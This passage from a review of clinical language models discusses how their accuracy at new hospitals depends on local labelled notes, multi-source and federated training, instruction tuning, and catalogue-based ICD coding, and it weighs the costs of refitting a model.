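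Predicting what will happen to a patient takes more examples than finding the name of a disease in a note, probably because an outcome such as readmission depends on many things the note doesn't mention. NYUTron's AUC for readmission rose by 7.3% between 100 and 1,000 labelled notes, but by only 2.2% between 10,000 and 392,336. Rahman and colleagues found a similar curve, with the steepest rise between 100 and 1,000.

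A model fine-tuned on a small local set can perform better if it was first trained on related tasks. *EHR-R1* (2025) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that was first trained on a broad range of health-record tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples per task, its average AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the same general model without the broad training. For predicting new diagnoses, its lead was largest at around 16 examples and then began to shrink.

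Earlier training at other institutions matters less when the new institution has plenty of labelled data. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) tested models that read patient records as text. Models trained elsewhere and then fine-tuned on all of the new institution's training data performed about as well as models trained only on that data.

For rare outcomes, the number of positive cases matters more than the total number of patients. *AutoAdapt* (2026) gives examples from MIMIC-IV in which only 8 to 30 patients per task had the outcome. The best starting model and the best number of parameters to update varied between tasks and hospitals. With so few positive cases, a handful of patients can change which choice looks best.

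### What do local labels repair?

A model fine-tuned on local labels can learn the hospital's abbreviations, its mix of patients and its annotators' rules at once, so an improvement doesn't show which of these caused the fall. The same applies to the improvements in Pakistan, to CancerBERT after refinement on Mayo notes, and to the n2c2 systems trained with notes from Seattle.

Researchers could separate the effects of local wording and case mix from those of local annotation rules by labelling local notes under the original dataset's rules and fine-tuning on them. They could also continue pretraining on unlabelled local notes.

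Jiang and colleagues compared NYUTron with an encoder pretrained partly on clinical notes from the University of Florida. With 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron did better at its own health system, but the lead disappeared as the number of labelled notes grew. Pretraining on local text may therefore help when labels are scarce. However, the Florida encoder was also pretrained on web pages and biomedical papers, so the source of the clinical notes wasn't the only difference.

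### Training on several sources

Joint training on several sources is a better test of whether a model has fitted one source too closely, because the new site supplies no labels. *HunFlair* converted 23 annotated biomedical corpora into a common format and trained one model per entity type on all the corpora that contained that type. On three corpora that were not used for training, its F1 was on average 7.3 points higher than the next best tool's.

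The number of corpora probably doesn't explain most of this lead. HUNER, an earlier tool, was trained on the same collection without a pretrained language model. In the original article's eight comparisons, HunFlair scored about 12 points higher than HUNER on average. HUNER scored about 4 points lower than older tools built for particular entity types.

The article cites earlier work in which HUNER, trained on several corpora, did much better on unseen corpora than models trained on one. That result supports the idea that fitting to a single corpus contributes to the fall, but it doesn't show whether the models fit the corpus's names and wording or its annotation rules. A common file format doesn't resolve disagreements over how to annotate words like "severe", and a model trained on all the corpora may learn a compromise between their rules.

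The clearest recent evidence from hospital notes comes from *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They used federated learning, which lets hospitals train a shared model without sharing notes. Each hospital fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on its own notes and sends only those parameters to a server. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more data or better results on a small validation set, and sends the averaged parameters back for another round.

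Hu and colleagues had compared LLaMA with BERT on the same corpora, all of which one project had annotated. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on both MIMIC-III and MTSamples without pooling their notes, identified entities in the i2b2 notes with an F1 of 0.860. Models fine-tuned on only one of the two sources averaged 0.801. Pooling all the notes gave an F1 of 0.863, only 0.003 higher than keeping them separate.

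The paper highlights a larger difference, 0.852 against 0.756, from an experiment that added the Texas notes as a third source. But adding them also lowered the baseline, the single-source average, from 0.801 to 0.756, which implies that the Llama model trained only on Texas notes scored about 0.67. By the same calculation, Bio+Clinical BERT scored about 0.76 after training on those notes, so the Llama training run may have gone badly.

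The six-point gain from training on two sources could come from variety or from the larger number of labelled notes. Another experiment shows that quantity matters. Li and colleagues shuffled the training data from all three sources and divided them among up to ten simulated sites, so every site had a similar mixture. Models trained at a single site still became much worse as that site's share of the data shrank.

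More notes didn't always help. Adding the Texas notes, by far the most numerous in Hu and colleagues' training data, lowered the federated model's F1 on i2b2 from 0.860 to 0.852. When the team pooled the notes directly, F1 on MIMIC-III fell from 0.856 to 0.840. They suggest that noisy annotations and differences in entities were responsible.

Because one project annotated all these corpora, the gain on i2b2 is evidence that text or case mix contributes to the fall. This evidence is stronger than Landi and colleagues' comparison of mixed and single specialties, in which the mixed set was also much smaller. But i2b2 and MIMIC-III include data from the same hospital, so this wasn't a test at an entirely new hospital.

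Notes from Yale provided an external test set, though it covered only 291 sentences from four patients. The federated model trained on three sources had an F1 of 0.73 with exact matching and 0.85 with relaxed matching, so boundary disagreements account for much of the remaining error. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.40 and 0.52. The article doesn't give a single-source model's score at Yale, so it's unclear from these results how much the variety of training sources contributed.

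### Training on many tasks

Instruction tuning varies the tasks as well as the sources. Each training example contains a written instruction, a text and the correct answer, so one model can learn to find names, classify documents and compare sentences. In a University of Washington thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) in the Clinical Domain*, Fu (2025) fine-tuned BioMistral-7B-DARE on 33 datasets in this form and tested it on 15 others.

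Fu compared the result with those of BERT-type models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on each test dataset. These models can serve as local references. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy for MedNLI and PubMedQA and F1 for the other datasets.

| Unseen dataset | BioMistral before | After instruction tuning | BERT fine-tuned on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
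| BC5CDR, diseases | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| NCBI-disease | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| i2b2 2010, relations | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Drug interactions | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| MedNLI | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average of 13 datasets (BLURB benchmark) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Instruction tuning reduced the gap to the local reference models from 40 points to about 20 on average. But the starting model had no fine-tuning for most of these tasks, so this doesn't show that instruction tuning transfers better than ordinary fine-tuning on one dataset. It apparently didn't for diseases, since BioBERT had done at least as well on each of the two disease corpora after training only on the other.

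The training collection may explain the contrast between chemicals and diseases, because it included a large corpus devoted to chemical names but none devoted to diseases. Success on a new dataset therefore seems to depend on training on similar data.

Part of the remaining loss comes from annotation rules. Relaxed matching raised F1 by an average of 15.5 points on five entity-recognition datasets, although it would also raise the reference models' scores somewhat. In relation extraction, recall was 10 to 70 points higher than precision, because the model often named a relation where the annotators had marked none. A short instruction doesn't convey all of a dataset's rules on what to leave out.

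Fu also varied the mixture of training tasks and, unlike most studies of variety, kept the total number of examples fixed, at 50,000. Training on five tasks gave better results on four unseen relation datasets than training on three, and training on three gave better results than training on one. Mixtures that included relation extraction always beat those that didn't.

In a similar experiment on biomedical names, fine-tuning on clinical notes alone made the model worse than before, and adding more notes made it worse still. Combining clinical and biomedical text worked better than using either alone, even when the total amount of text was the same. These experiments support the idea that narrow fine-tuning data is a cause of the fall, but they also show that varied data works best when some of it is close to the new task.

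### Training on a coding catalogue

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* describes training without any hospital text. A team in Mainz turned public German catalogues into 518,116 questions and answers, most of them about tumour diagnoses and their codes. They fine-tuned eight general models on these questions. On 2,024 tumour descriptions from Mainz, the share of exactly correct ICD-10 codes rose from 1–24% before fine-tuning to 41–58% after.

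On 87 descriptions from Erlangen, the same fine-tuned models scored between 63% and 86%, higher than on the Mainz test. Neither hospital supplied training data, so both tests are external, and the higher scores reflect a difference between the two test sets.

Erlangen's narrower range of cancers doesn't explain the difference by itself. Of its 87 descriptions, 66 concern cancers of the lip, mouth or throat, and in Mainz the median accuracy on those codes was 27%. In Erlangen, the median over all codes was about 74%. A model with that score must have coded at least about 65% of the 66 descriptions correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the other 21.

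The Erlangen descriptions must therefore have been easier to code. Reviewers judged that only 70 of 100 sampled descriptions from Mainz contained enough information to determine the exact code. Some, for example, didn't specify whether a kidney tumour was malignant. Incomplete descriptions don't fully explain the difference, because the best model correctly coded only 69% of the complete Mainz descriptions, compared with 86% of all the Erlangen descriptions.

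The descriptions from Erlangen may also have been worded more like the catalogue. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 47 to 72 points in Erlangen, compared with 30 to 40 in Mainz, even though the team had removed Erlangen descriptions that exactly matched a catalogue entry. A hospital whose doctors write descriptions like those in Mainz should expect accuracy closer to that in Mainz.

A model can't learn one hospital's templates from the catalogue, so the large gains suggest that the models had mainly lacked knowledge of the codes. Varied wording seems to matter as well. The catalogue had about 17 descriptions per ICD-10 code, but only about three per code for a second system, which covers the tumour's location. Accuracy on that system in Mainz reached only 22% to 40%. The team attributes this partly to the catalogue having fewer synonyms, but the models probably also knew less about that system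 before fine-tuning.

Real descriptions from hospitals still raise F1 a lot. The paper cites Kreuzthaler and colleagues, who matched Austrian diagnoses to coded examples. Their F1 was 0.55 to 0.61 with catalogue entries alone and 0.86 to 0.87 with millions of coded descriptions from ten hospitals. However, the test descriptions came from the same hospitals, so the higher scores are internal.

### What does refitting cost?

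A model's old test scores no longer apply once it has been refitted, so each hospital needs labelled notes for testing as well as for training. If a hospital labels 300 notes and trains on 200, the remaining 100 give only a rough estimate of accuracy. One test isn't enough either, because performance can fall sharply on later notes even at a hospital that supplied training data, as ClinicLLM's did at Hospital 4.

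Refitting can also cause forgetting, which would make the model worse at the hospital it came from. The clearest check is an imaging study, *Comparing the performance of a deep learning-based lung gross tumour volume segmentation*, which describes a Dutch model that outlines lung tumours on scans. After retraining on fewer than 100 Indian cases, the model did significantly better on new Indian patients, with no significant change on a Dutch test set. The team stopped training early to limit forgetting.

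If a hospital uses the refitted model only for its own patients, worse performance elsewhere doesn't matter to it. A company or hospital network that wants one model for every site would have to retest it at all of them after each update to check for such a loss.
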